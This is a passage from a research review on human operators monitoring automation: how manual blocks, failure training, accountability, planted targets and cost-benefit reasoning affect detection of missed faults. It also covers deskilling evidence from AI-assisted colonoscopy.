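People without flight training did the same three tasks as before. Automation handled the gauges for the first 40 minutes, and then participants took over for ten. Automation handled them for the next 20 minutes, participants for another ten, and automation for the last 40. In a control group, automation handled the gauges throughout.

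Both groups detected few of the automation's misses in the first 40 minutes. Overall, detection was significantly higher after the manual blocks than before them. The researchers concluded that repeated manual blocks can sustain the benefit over prolonged periods. They had suggested beforehand that such a result would mean monitoring problems could be eliminated "for an indefinite period of time".

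Two manual blocks in two hours are limited evidence for that conclusion. Nobody had only one block, so the experiment can't show what the second one added. The paper's significance test compares detection before and after the blocks, so the improvement could include the effects of the first block and of ordinary practice. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants.

The researchers propose scheduling manual blocks according to the detection rate an employer wants, with more frequent blocks for a higher rate. The employer would need to know how fast the gain fades. If half of it disappears in 20 minutes, keeping at least half would take a 10-minute manual block after every 20 minutes of automation, and operators would spend a third of their time monitoring manually. If half of it survives for a week, one short block a week would be enough. Nobody has measured how fast the gain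 fades well enough to choose between such schedules.

### Shorter blocks without a lasting gain

*Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), a later doctoral dissertation, found no lasting gain to renew. In its experiment, 54 students worked with the flight battery in four 25-minute sessions. Half took over the gauges for five minutes at a time, with about 20 minutes of automation in between. The automation caught 30%, 60% or 90% of malfunctions, and each combination of schedule and reliability had nine students.

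Students detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they watched the gauges by hand, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. A period of manual monitoring is of little use if the improvement ends with it, because good automation would have caught most of those malfunctions anyway.

Spacing probably doesn't explain the conflict with the 1993 result, because both experiments had about 20 minutes of automation between manual blocks. Jones's manual blocks were half as long, so students got less practice at spotting malfunctions in each one. That difference could matter if the benefit comes from practice, but it would matter less if the benefit comes from feeling involved, since two minutes of manual flying at a time were enough to make student pilots look at their instruments more.

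The automation's reliability also differed between the experiments. In the original manual-block experiment, it caught about 56% of malfunctions, close to the middle of Jones's three levels. A carry-over that appeared only at that level could have disappeared in an average over all three.

Jones's experiment makes a large carry-over at every level of reliability unlikely. If scores varied about as much as in Bailey's experiments, comparing 27 students with 27 others would almost certainly have detected a gain of 30 percentage points, like the one in the 1990s, and would more often than not have detected a gain of 15 points. But each group had only nine students at each level, so a comparison at any single level would have missed even a 30-point gain about three times in ten.

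### Where people looked over 90 minutes

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues (2021) followed the effect of manual blocks from one ten-minute session to the next. Eighty students, in eight groups of ten, did the flight tasks for 90 minutes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In each session the gauges malfunctioned 16 times, and the automation caught 0, 9, 14 or all 16 malfunctions, depending on the group. Half the students kept the automation throughout, while the others monitored the gauges manually in the fourth and seventh sessions.

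When static automation caught everything, students looked at the gauges for 77 seconds in the first session and 22 seconds in the last. With the two manual sessions, the time fell from 76 seconds to 36. Avril and colleagues concluded that manual sessions greatly reduced the change in where people looked. But the two declines differ by about 15 seconds, with a standard error of about 18, so for perfect automation the difference could easily be due to chance.

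The results for the students who took over the gauges show more about timing.

| Session | Seconds spent looking at the gauges, automation caught 16 of 16 | Misses detected, automation caught 14 of 16 | Misses detected, automation caught 9 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 (manual) | 112 | 79% | 94% |
| 5 | 58 | 70% | 87% |
| 6 | 40 | 70% | 97% |
| 7 (manual) | 114 | 82% | 97% |
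| 8 | 56 | 65% | 99% |
| 9 | 36 | 65% | 94% |

In the manual sessions, the percentages cover all 16 malfunctions.

With perfect automation, students looked at the gauges slightly more in the ten minutes after each manual session than in the ten minutes before it, but the increase disappeared in the following ten minutes. They looked at the gauges about as much after the second manual session as after the first, so repetition seems to have renewed the effect without making it last longer. These changes are small and averaged over only ten people, so they need confirmation.

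When the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each session, students' detection of the other two rose from 50% to 70% after the first manual session and stayed near that level. This is weak evidence of a lasting gain, because the same students had detected 60% in the first session, students with equally reliable static automation detected 75% in the last, and each student had only two misses to find per session.

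The result for the least reliable automation in the table fits the 1990s experiments better. In the last session, students who had taken over the gauges detected 94% of misses, while students with static automation detected 73%. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the first group had started about ten points ahead.

Perhaps people keep looking after a manual block only if they soon find malfunctions, as they would when the automation misses seven in ten minutes but not when it is perfect. In that case, though, Jones's students with 30% or 60% reliable automation should have benefited too. If the small studies of the 1990s overstated the size of the carry-over, all these experiments would be consistent with one that is much smaller than 30 points and lasts for minutes. Most automation in real use is closer to perfect, and with perfect automation the extra looking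 lasted less than 20 minutes.

### How long one failure affects behaviour

The effect of an automation failure may last longer than that of a period of manual work. The best evidence is the Berlin experiment in which half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Reichenbach and colleagues reported it in 2010. The second experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues has the same participants and figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

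The students had worked with the aid for either half an hour or two hours before the final wrong diagnosis. The benefit of the early failure looks less durable when the two groups are considered separately.

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses (half an hour) | After 20 correct diagnoses (two hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

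Almost all of the benefit comes from the students who worked for half an hour. After two hours, the early failure made a difference of one student. There were too few errors to tell whether the benefit fades within two hours or lasts.

The records of what students checked are more encouraging. Over the two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not narrow significantly. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. If so, employers will learn little about when operators need more training by asking how much they trust a system.

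The final failure lowered trust less in students who had already experienced one. Refresher training might therefore change people's opinion of the automation less each time, though it could still keep them checking it.

A long run of correct diagnoses did not make people more careless, although the researchers had expected it to. Among students who had not experienced the early failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, although the difference was not significant. The experiment is therefore a weak test of durability, because a remedy has to withstand the habits people form while automation works well, and two hours of good performance apparently did little to form them. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, while researchers have to reproduce them in the laboratory in hours.

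These were all commission errors, so they do not show how long a person would keep looking for faults that the aid had not reported.

### When the automation gets worse after training

Training can also go out of date because the automation changes. Operators who have learned how often a system misses problems may keep expecting that rate after a worn sensor or a software update has raised it. They will get no message about the change, so they have to infer it from the errors they notice.

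Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, estimated how large such a decline must be before people report it. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. They then checked its output for another 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought its reliability had fallen. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. Its errors were false alarms in some scenarios and misses in others.

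The researchers fitted a curve of the form

log-odds of a report = a + b × loss,

so that the loss needed for a 50% chance of a report is −a/b. After 100 trials, for an aid that started at 90%, a was −2.359 and b was 0.514, which gives a threshold of 4.59 percentage points. For an aid that started at 75%, the threshold was 2.52 points.

So people who had learned to expect a better aid needed a larger decline before they reported it, but they were not necessarily worse at telling a declining aid from a stable one. The fitted curves imply these chances that a typical participant would report a decline within 100 trials.

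| Actual loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the 75% aid, people often reported a decline that had not happened, which partly explains its lower threshold. A real five-point decline raised the chance of a report by 37 percentage points for that aid and by 46 for the 90% aid. This makes sense because a fall from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth.

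These participants knew that the aid might get worse, and looking for a decline was part of their job. An operator without that instruction would probably need stronger evidence to notice one. Operators also see only some of the evidence, because they cannot count the misses they overlook. Suppose the automation goes from five misses a month to ten, and the operator notices 40% of them. She will see an increase from two to four, which she could easily mistake for bad luck.

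Tan and colleagues suggest that displays should summarise a system's past performance, so that people can recognise a trend in scattered errors. Their estimates combine false alarms and misses, so they do not show whether people are slower to notice an increase in misses. The summary would also have to include misses discovered later, or it would leave out the same misses that the operator's memory does.

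### Accountability over time

None of the accountability experiments described so far measured how long an effect on omissions lasts. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* describes an experiment in which a diagnostic aid failed twice, but the failures came close together. Participants learned to run a simulated process with instructions that encouraged either more or less attentiveness, partly by stressing engagement and accountability. The aid first failed during a new fault, after several routine ones. This failure significantly impaired people's diagnosis and handling of the fault, with comparatively few differences between the groups. Because the instructions combined accountability with engagement, the experiment would not have isolated the effect of accountability even over a longer period.

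The effect of accountability might wear off even if an employer keeps asking operators to justify their work, especially if they notice that nobody reads their explanations. It might also outlast the requests, if operators keep the habit of checking. In the forecasting tournament, the advantage of being held accountable for outcomes grew over ten months, which offers some hope for continuing accountability, though few operators get regular scores as the forecasters did.

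### A study that could measure durability

To find out how long each remedy works, researchers would have to follow operators for months. They could randomly assign operators to normal practice, accountability for their readings, training that includes automation misses, or a period of doing the task manually. They would then plant automation misses one day, one month and six months later and count how many operators noticed them.

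Each person should face only one of these tests. In the Berlin training experiment, the untrained students seem to have learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. Repeated tests could train the control group in the same way and make a lasting remedy seem to have worn off. Planted misses should also be rare, so that people don't stay alert just because they expect another test.

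This makes the study large. If people notice 50% of planted misses under normal practice and 70% with a remedy, researchers need about 93 people per group at each date for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups and three dates would take about 1,100 people.

Testing whether repetition renews the gains would require three more groups, one for each remedy. Each group would receive its remedy a second time after three months and take the test at six months alongside people who had received it once. For accountability, the test would compare operators who still have to explain their work with operators whose employer has stopped asking them to. The extra groups would bring the total to about 1,400 people, roughly 25 times as many as Jones tested.

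A smaller study could record how often operators open their readings and plant only a few misses at the end. Researchers could use the log to see week by week whether checking declines, and whether another manual block or training failure restores it. The planted misses would test whether operators still catch anything when they check.

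## How much checking is worth its cost?

An operator whose log shows her opening fewer readings every week may still be checking enough. She may have checked more than necessary at first, and she may now be using the time better. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a rare failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention optimally among several displays will miss some events. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than an optimal observer would have.

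Suppose two operators in Skitka's flight simulation both read the gauges every 20 seconds, and so catch half of the ten-second events. If only one of them has time to look more often, only that operator is complacent, although their detection rates are identical. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

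### When a check pays for itself

By a simple rule, an operator should check an unflagged case when

p × d × H > c.

- p is the chance that the case hides a problem. It equals 1 minus the negative predictive value.
- d is the chance that the check finds the problem if there is one.
- H is the harm that finding the problem now would avoid. If a colleague would find it next week anyway, H includes only the harm done in the meantime.
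- c is the cost of the check, including the operator's time, anything that goes wrong elsewhere while the operator is looking, and the cost of false reports.

H and c have to be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of work.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases have a problem, and that the automation flags 47 of them and raises no false alarms. The other three problems are among the 953 unflagged cases, so p is 3/953, or about 0.3%. If each check takes one minute and never misses a problem, finding one problem takes about 318 minutes on average. It takes 512 minutes if checks find 62% of problems, and 908 minutes if they find 35%. In the laboratory experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected 35% of problems before the manual block and 62% after it. These rates are used here only as an illustration, since people may detect problems at a different rate in one-minute checks of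 real cases.

Whether 512 minutes is too much depends on how much harm a missed problem causes. If each miss leads to 600 minutes of avoidable repair work, checks that find 62% of problems save more time than they take, but checks that find 35% do not. If a miss leads to only 200 minutes of work, even perfect checks take more time than they save. If it leads to 2,000 minutes, even checks that find 35% of problems are worthwhile.

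The automation's reliability matters just as much.

| Problems flagged, of 50 | Minutes per problem found, if checks never fail | If checks find 62% | If checks find 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39 | 63 | 111 |
| 40 | 96 | 155 | 274 |
| 47 | 318 | 512 | 908 |
| 49 | 951 | 1,534 | 2,717 |

If the automation flags 49 problems instead of 47, an operator has to do three times as much checking to find one that it missed. Checking less is then the right response, unless a miss does at least three times as much harm as before. If problems were ten times rarer, every figure in the table would be about ten times higher.

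These averages cover all unflagged cases, but operators can often do better by choosing which ones to check. Suppose 100 of the cases are of a kind the automation handles badly, and they contain two of the three hidden problems. Perfect checks of those 100 would find a problem every 50 minutes on average, while checking the other 853 would take 853 minutes to find one. Knowing where the automation tends to fail can therefore save more time than checking each case faster.

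The rule also limits how much time a remedy can usefully take. If operators check all 953 cases anyway, raising their detection rate from 35% to 62% finds another 0.8 problems per 1,000 cases. At 600 minutes of harm per problem, that is worth about eight hours of work, so a remedy that takes more than eight hours per 1,000 cases would lose time overall.

### What the remedies cost

During a manual block, the automation stops catching problems, so the person working alone can miss more malfunctions. Detection rates measured after the block don't include this loss, but it can be estimated from the 90-minute experiment by Avril and colleagues. Just before their first manual session, students whose automation caught 14 of 16 malfunctions found half of the other two, for a combined 15. Working by hand, the students caught 79%, or between 12 and 13, so the block let through about 2.4 extra malfunctions.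 Afterwards they found 70% of the automation's misses instead of 50%, which adds only 0.4 detections every ten minutes. That gain would have to last an hour to make up for the block.

When the automation caught only nine of the 16 malfunctions, the manual block did not reduce detection, and students caught about 15 either way. Each group had only ten students, so the figures are rough, but the pattern should be general. With better automation, more detections are lost during a manual block, and fewer misses remain for the block to prevent. An employer could reduce the losses by leaving the automation running in the background and letting it report anything the operator had not found within a few seconds.

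People working manually also lose other benefits of automation. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students managed faults in AutoCAMS either by hand or with one of three aids. Students with an aid performed better on both the main task and the side tasks, and rated their workload lower. Frequent manual blocks would add the effort of switching control back and forth.

Remedies that leave the automation in charge require people to watch it more closely, which is itself work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) points out that an operator cannot simply forget a fully automated task, because it has become an extra monitoring task. Onnasch and colleagues measured how much such monitoring can detract from other work. Students whose alarm flagged only 11 of every 16 malfunctions came to look at the gauges as much as students with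 no alarm, and looked less and less at the target they were tracking. Their tracking error rose from 117.6 to 126.9 over half an hour, while every other group's fell. But this group of 13 had started with the lowest error and finished level with the rest, so an unusually good start may explain part of the rise. Workload ratings fell over the session, so they gave no sign of extra effort.

Onnasch and colleagues also cite a 2007 analysis of 22 studies, in which Wickens and Dixon found that people did worse with automation that was less than about 70% reliable than with no automation at all. Making up for its errors took disproportionate effort.

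In Bahner and colleagues' study, students trained with misses opened 4.6 more readings per minute than the others while the aid was silent. Over the 100-minute test, they each made about 0.66 fewer omission errors and, if that difference held throughout, opened about 460 more readings. That is roughly 700 extra readings per omission prevented, or 12 minutes of clicking at one second per reading. Those 12 minutes are worth spending if they prevent an operator from missing a leak in a life-support system. The extra checking could also have hurt the students' performance on their side tasks, which the researchers did not measure.

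Warnings can take up people's time and achieve little, as with the hiring dashboard that Kupfer and colleagues tested. Accountability can also take effort away from other work, as it did in Wilkins's hospital game.

### Too little trust

Staging failures may also make people distrust automation that is usually right. The aid in the Berlin training missed two faults in ten, far more than most working systems would. An operator who expects the same rate at a plant where the automation misses one fault in 100 will overestimate p by a factor of 20, and may spend hours on checks that are not worth making.

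Many people underrate good automation even without such training. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on decision aids, found that people often thought an aid was less reliable than it was, and that false alarms reduced their trust more than misses did. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students judged the two least reliable alarms accurately on average, but they estimated that an alarm flagging 94% of malfunctions caught only 87%. This implies they thought it missed about twice as many as it did.

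Yet those students still overlooked about half of the events that alarm missed. Low trust does not reliably lead to more checking, so operators could complain about a system and still not watch it. Distrust can also lead to needless checking that harms other work, as it did for Dixon's students, whose tracking suffered when their aid gave many false alarms.

### Noticing more or reporting more

An operator can raise her detection rate without getting any better at finding problems, simply by reporting anything that looks slightly odd. Researchers separate the two by also counting how often people report a problem where there is none. They then calculate

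sensitivity = z(share of problems reported) − z(share of problem-free cases reported),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose an operator reports a problem in 50% of cases that have a hidden one and in 5% of cases that have none. Her sensitivity is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. After some remedy, those rates rise to 70% and 13%. Her sensitivity is still about 1.64, so she is no better at telling the two kinds of case apart, only more willing to report problems.

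Among the 953 unflagged cases in the earlier example, this change would find 0.6 more problems and produce about 77 more false reports. If each false report takes 30 minutes to clear up, the employer would spend over 2,300 minutes to avoid 360 minutes of harm. If the false-report rate had stayed at 5%, the same rise in detection would have been an improvement, because it would not have added false reports.

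Few of the experiments on remedies can separate better detection from greater readiness to report. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Onnasch and colleagues give a count of false reports, and the main gains after manual blocks are in detection rate. Skitka counted any response as noticing, which would favour a student who pressed buttons freely. Readiness to report probably explains little of the improvement in these tasks, because a gauge pointer is plainly inside or outside its range. It could explain much more in work with ambiguous evidence, such as reading scans.

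Three studies measured both correct detections and false alarms, although none directly tested a remedy for omissions. Cymek's pairs of image searchers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type in a correction rejected fewer values, both wrong and correct, so the extra step mainly made them less willing to object. The curves fitted by Tan and colleagues imply that people's sensitivity to a five-point decline in reliability was about 0.96 for the aid that started at 75% and 1.47 for the one that started at 90%. People still needed a larger decline before they reported it in the better aid, because they were more cautious about reporting.

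How readily an operator should report a problem depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020), writing about systems that detect inattentive drivers, object that most researchers treat false alarms and misses as equally bad without giving a reason. If a miss wastes 600 minutes and a false report wastes 30, an operator should report any case with more than about a 5% chance of a problem (30/630). DiMatteo and colleagues add that many false alarms are acceptable if warnings stay effective when people hear them often. Evidence that false alarms reduce trust suggests that warnings often won't stay effective.

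### When looking less is sensible

The strongest evidence that people can check less without doing harm is the count of malfunctions that neither the person nor the alarm caught. In a study by Onnasch and colleagues, about 0.5 malfunctions went undetected every ten minutes with the most reliable alarm, compared with about 1.3 with the least reliable one. Students with the most reliable alarm had the best overall result even though they looked at the gauges less and caught the smallest share of the malfunctions the alarm missed. By the last ten minutes, however, the groups with alarms no longer differed significantly. The researchers regard the reduced monitoring as appropriate because it freed attention for the other tasks.

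If students had used that attention well, though, they should have done better at their other tasks. In the last ten minutes, students with the best alarm had a tracking error of 129.6, compared with 124.6 for students with no alarm. They also managed their fuel no better. Perhaps they were already tracking as well as they could, and a few more glances at the gauges would not have hurt their performance. The rule would then justify those glances even if they had only a small chance of revealing a problem.

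Comparing people with an optimal observer gives a more direct test. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built a model that scores how efficiently a person divides attention in a flight simulation, and applied it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimal observer. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit as the explanation for these people's poor detection.

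Researchers can reach different verdicts on the same operator because the standard for ideal checking is open to dispute. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the simple rule, people should look less as reliability improves. A model could give Bagheri and Jamieson's result if it based the ideal interval between checks on how quickly gauges can go out of range, and not on how rarely the automation misses a fault.

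AutoCAMS has a clearer standard, because two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. Students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average, but whether they should have opened the rest depends on how much harm a wrong repair would do. One of the 12 diagnoses in their test was wrong, and a repair takes 60 seconds. If a wrong repair only wasted that minute, a full check would be worth at most 60/12 = 5 seconds. On a real spacecraft, where the same mistake could endanger the crew, a full check would be worth far more. Researchers can call skipped checks complacent only after deciding which of these harms the participants should have had in mind.

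No such short list exists for an alarm that stays silent. Bahner and colleagues could therefore show that trained students checked more than the others, but not that either group checked too little.

Operators also have to estimate p, usually from their own experience. Aerossurance describes a paper by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, who proposes replacing the label "complacency" with two questions, whether people perceive a risk and how much of it they accept. Aerossurance also describes a 2015 near miss on a railway near Doncaster. A team had walked back along the track with trains running and come to no harm, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch.

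A serious risk can remain even after hundreds of uneventful checks. To be 95% confident that no more than 3 in 953 unflagged cases hide a problem, an operator would have to check about 950 of them, find nothing, and be sure that each check would have caught any problem. An operator who stops after 50 uneventful checks may turn out to be right, but doesn't yet have enough evidence to know.

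## Do these remedies work in real jobs?

An airport baggage screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb, so she can't learn from experience how likely she is to miss one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag while she is working. After she responds, the machine displays a message that the threat was projected. This is like failure-exposure training that continues for as long as she has the job.

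Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give two reasons to expect projected threats to help. Screeners see threats more often, and they get regular feedback, which real bags almost never provide.

The system also makes screeners accountable for their results. It records each person's hit rate, the share of projected threats they catch. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. The airport knows where every projected threat is, so a screener's score reflects every miss.

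Chance still affects the score. A screener who catches 88% of projected threats in the long run and sees 50 a month will score 80% or less about one month in 14. An airport that retrained people after a single bad month would retrain some good screeners.

### Fakes that look fake

A projected threat is a fair test only if it looks like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% of such images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. For example, a threat seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

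Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught about 82% of the rest, so the flaws alone need not have inflated the score by much. A greater worry is that screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so we can't compare the two directly, but a high score on projected threats doesn't guarantee that screeners will catch real ones.

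Riz à Porta and colleagues infer from research on feedback and motivation that the system could improve detection. They did not compare screeners who had the system with screeners who did not. A direct test would make that comparison by counting how many real weapons undercover inspectors got past each group. Even if screeners with the system missed fewer weapons, there would be some doubt about which part of it helped, because they get the planted threats, the feedback and the minimum score together.

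The main experiment on accountability alone is still the 2000 study of students, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites. The study of airline pilots was closer to real work, but making pilots accountable had no significant effect.

Spotting a projected gun also differs from catching a failure that automation missed. The screener inspects every bag anyway, whereas an operator who relies on an alarm has to decide to check a gauge without a prompt. Threat image projection shows that an industry can plant failures in live work on a large scale, but it is weak evidence that doing so reduces omission errors.

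### Why rare problems are easy to miss

Experiments on visual search, many by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, provide more direct evidence on planted targets. People without special training searched for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. They missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate in one such task rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

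No automation had checked these images first, but the effect matters for automated monitoring because problems are rare among the cases that good automation leaves unflagged. In the earlier example, 5% of the 1,000 cases had a problem, but only 0.3% of the unflagged cases did. Breast cancer is about as rare among women who attend screening in North America, at three or four cases per 1,000 according to Wolfe's 2016 summary of his research, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

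Wolfe, Evans and Birdwell also tested whether rarity affects experts. They added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal workload over many months, with the radiologists' consent. Radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a separate set. In the normal workload, they missed about 30% of these cancers, more than twice the share they missed in the separate set, where half the cases had cancer. They also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the normal workload. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for half of the cancers missed in screening. That is a rough inference, because the radiologists knew they were being tested when they read the separate set, and may have been more careful for that reason too.

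*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly in either respect. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

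### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe's team tried several ways to reduce these misses. Slowing people's responses did not help, nor did having two people search the same images. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that increased detection was adding short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback.

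Participants practised on 300 luggage images, half of which had a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of these had a target. Among them, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half with a target, and told participants after each burst image whether they were right. With the bursts, participants missed no larger a share of targets when targets were rare than when they were common.

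The bursts increased the number of images by 40% and added 200 planted targets to help people find 20 real ones. They also raised false alarms. Participants seem to have become more willing to report a target, but their ability to tell targets from other items stayed about the same. In two later studies, with baggage screeners and with cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical samples, bursts improved that ability as well as making people more willing to report targets. Those studies are the best evidence that bursts could help professionals. In 2016, Wolfe wrote that his team had not yet had the chance to try bursts in radiology.

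Chen and Howe also warn that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images, which would take less than ten minutes at ten seconds per image. A manual block also lets people meet problems often for a while, and in the 90-minute flight experiment by Avril and colleagues, the extra attention to the gauges after a manual session was likewise gone within 20 minutes.

Whether finding more targets justifies more false alarms depends on the job. Suppose that 3.5 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, that radiologists miss 30% of these cancers, and that bursts would halve the number missed. The radiologists would find about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women. If they also recalled an extra 3% of healthy women for further tests, they would make 30 more recalls, or nearly 60 for each extra cancer found. Many people would accept that many false alarms to find a cancer, but few would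 accept them to find a clerical error.

### Planting targets throughout the work

To avoid the fading, Chen and Howe spread planted targets through the whole task. They compared this with the double reading that a breast-screening service in Australia uses. In the double-reading condition, two people searched each image independently and a third settled disagreements. In the planted-target condition, one person searched each image, and the time saved went into searching extra images that always had a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the planted targets and got feedback only on those.

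In both of Chen and Howe's experiments, planted targets made people more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved sensitivity compared with double reading. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But each experiment had only 14 people doing the initial searches, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Planted targets also seem to have done about as well as a second reader for the same amount of work. They could therefore help an employer who can't find enough second readers, if someone can make realistic fakes.

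Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit with simpler images in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among similar Ls, and one image in ten had a T. Adding 50 images with feedback improved detection of the rare Ts in the ordinary images, whether the extra images came all at once or were scattered through the task. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less. A T is easy to tell from an L once seen, which may be why the students missed fewer targets without the rise in false alarms that occurred when people searched luggage.

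Another of their experiments suggests that planting failures at work may help people find only the kind that was planted. Students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Similarly, Wolfe's team had found that people were better at spotting a rare tool if another tool appeared often, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. The Berlin students who trained with missed faults were also no better protected against wrong diagnoses. A screener who practises on a library of familiar bombs may be no better at noticing an unfamiliar one, and her hit rate on the familiar bombs will not show this.

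Eye tracking helps explain why the benefit is so narrow. With planted targets, students found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%. They looked sooner at items that resembled the target they had met most often, but they did not look at significantly more items before deciding that nothing was there. If planted failures work the same way in a control room, they will make operators quicker to notice the kinds of fault the trainers chose, but won't make them check more gauges.

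These studies also refine the earlier suggestion that people need feedback to learn from automation failures. Caruso and colleagues found that people who received feedback after every case shifted further towards reporting nothing. When problems are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn how rare problems are. Becker and colleagues tested whether feedback was necessary and concluded that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Employers who use feedback to keep operators searching should therefore probably give it on planted problems and real misses, but not after every uneventful check. However, these tasks showed people each image in turn, and an operator who never opens a reading may still need someone to tell her what she missed before she will start looking.

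### Flying by hand and examining without AI

Airline pilots still do some flying by hand, which is the closest equivalent to a manual block in ordinary work. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow, because it was concerned that constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. The advice is meant to preserve that skill and is not based on evidence that pilots who fly by hand catch more of what the automation misses, although student pilots in a simulator did look at their instruments more after two short periods of hand-flying.

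Colonoscopy shows more clearly how using AI affects a skill, because doctors regularly do the examination both with and without it. The AI draws a box around suspected polyps on the video, and the doctor is still supposed to look for any it misses. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths in examinations without AI after their clinics introduced it than before. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as the only direct evidence its search found on whether clinicians lose skill through using AI.

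The researchers looked back at 1,443 examinations done without AI at four centres, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between patients, seasonal variation or a decline already under way could explain some of the fall.

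A later trial in Norway found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| What counted as a finding | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
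| Examinations with a finding, before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Examinations with a finding, without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Use of AI during the later period | Continued in other examinations | Stopped |

The last row may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their performance without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that detection may decline while AI is in regular use and recover after it is removed. If so, the Polish doctors' results may reflect a habit of searching less, which they carried into examinations without AI, more than a loss of skill.

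The Polish study counted small adenomas but the Norwegian trial did not, so the trial could have missed a decline in finding them. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the estimated change in the odds of a finding was −7% (95% confidence interval −24% to +12%). A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Several of them did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

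If the Polish result is right, it is also a problem for manual blocks. Those doctors already alternated between working with and without AI, yet their unaided detection fell.

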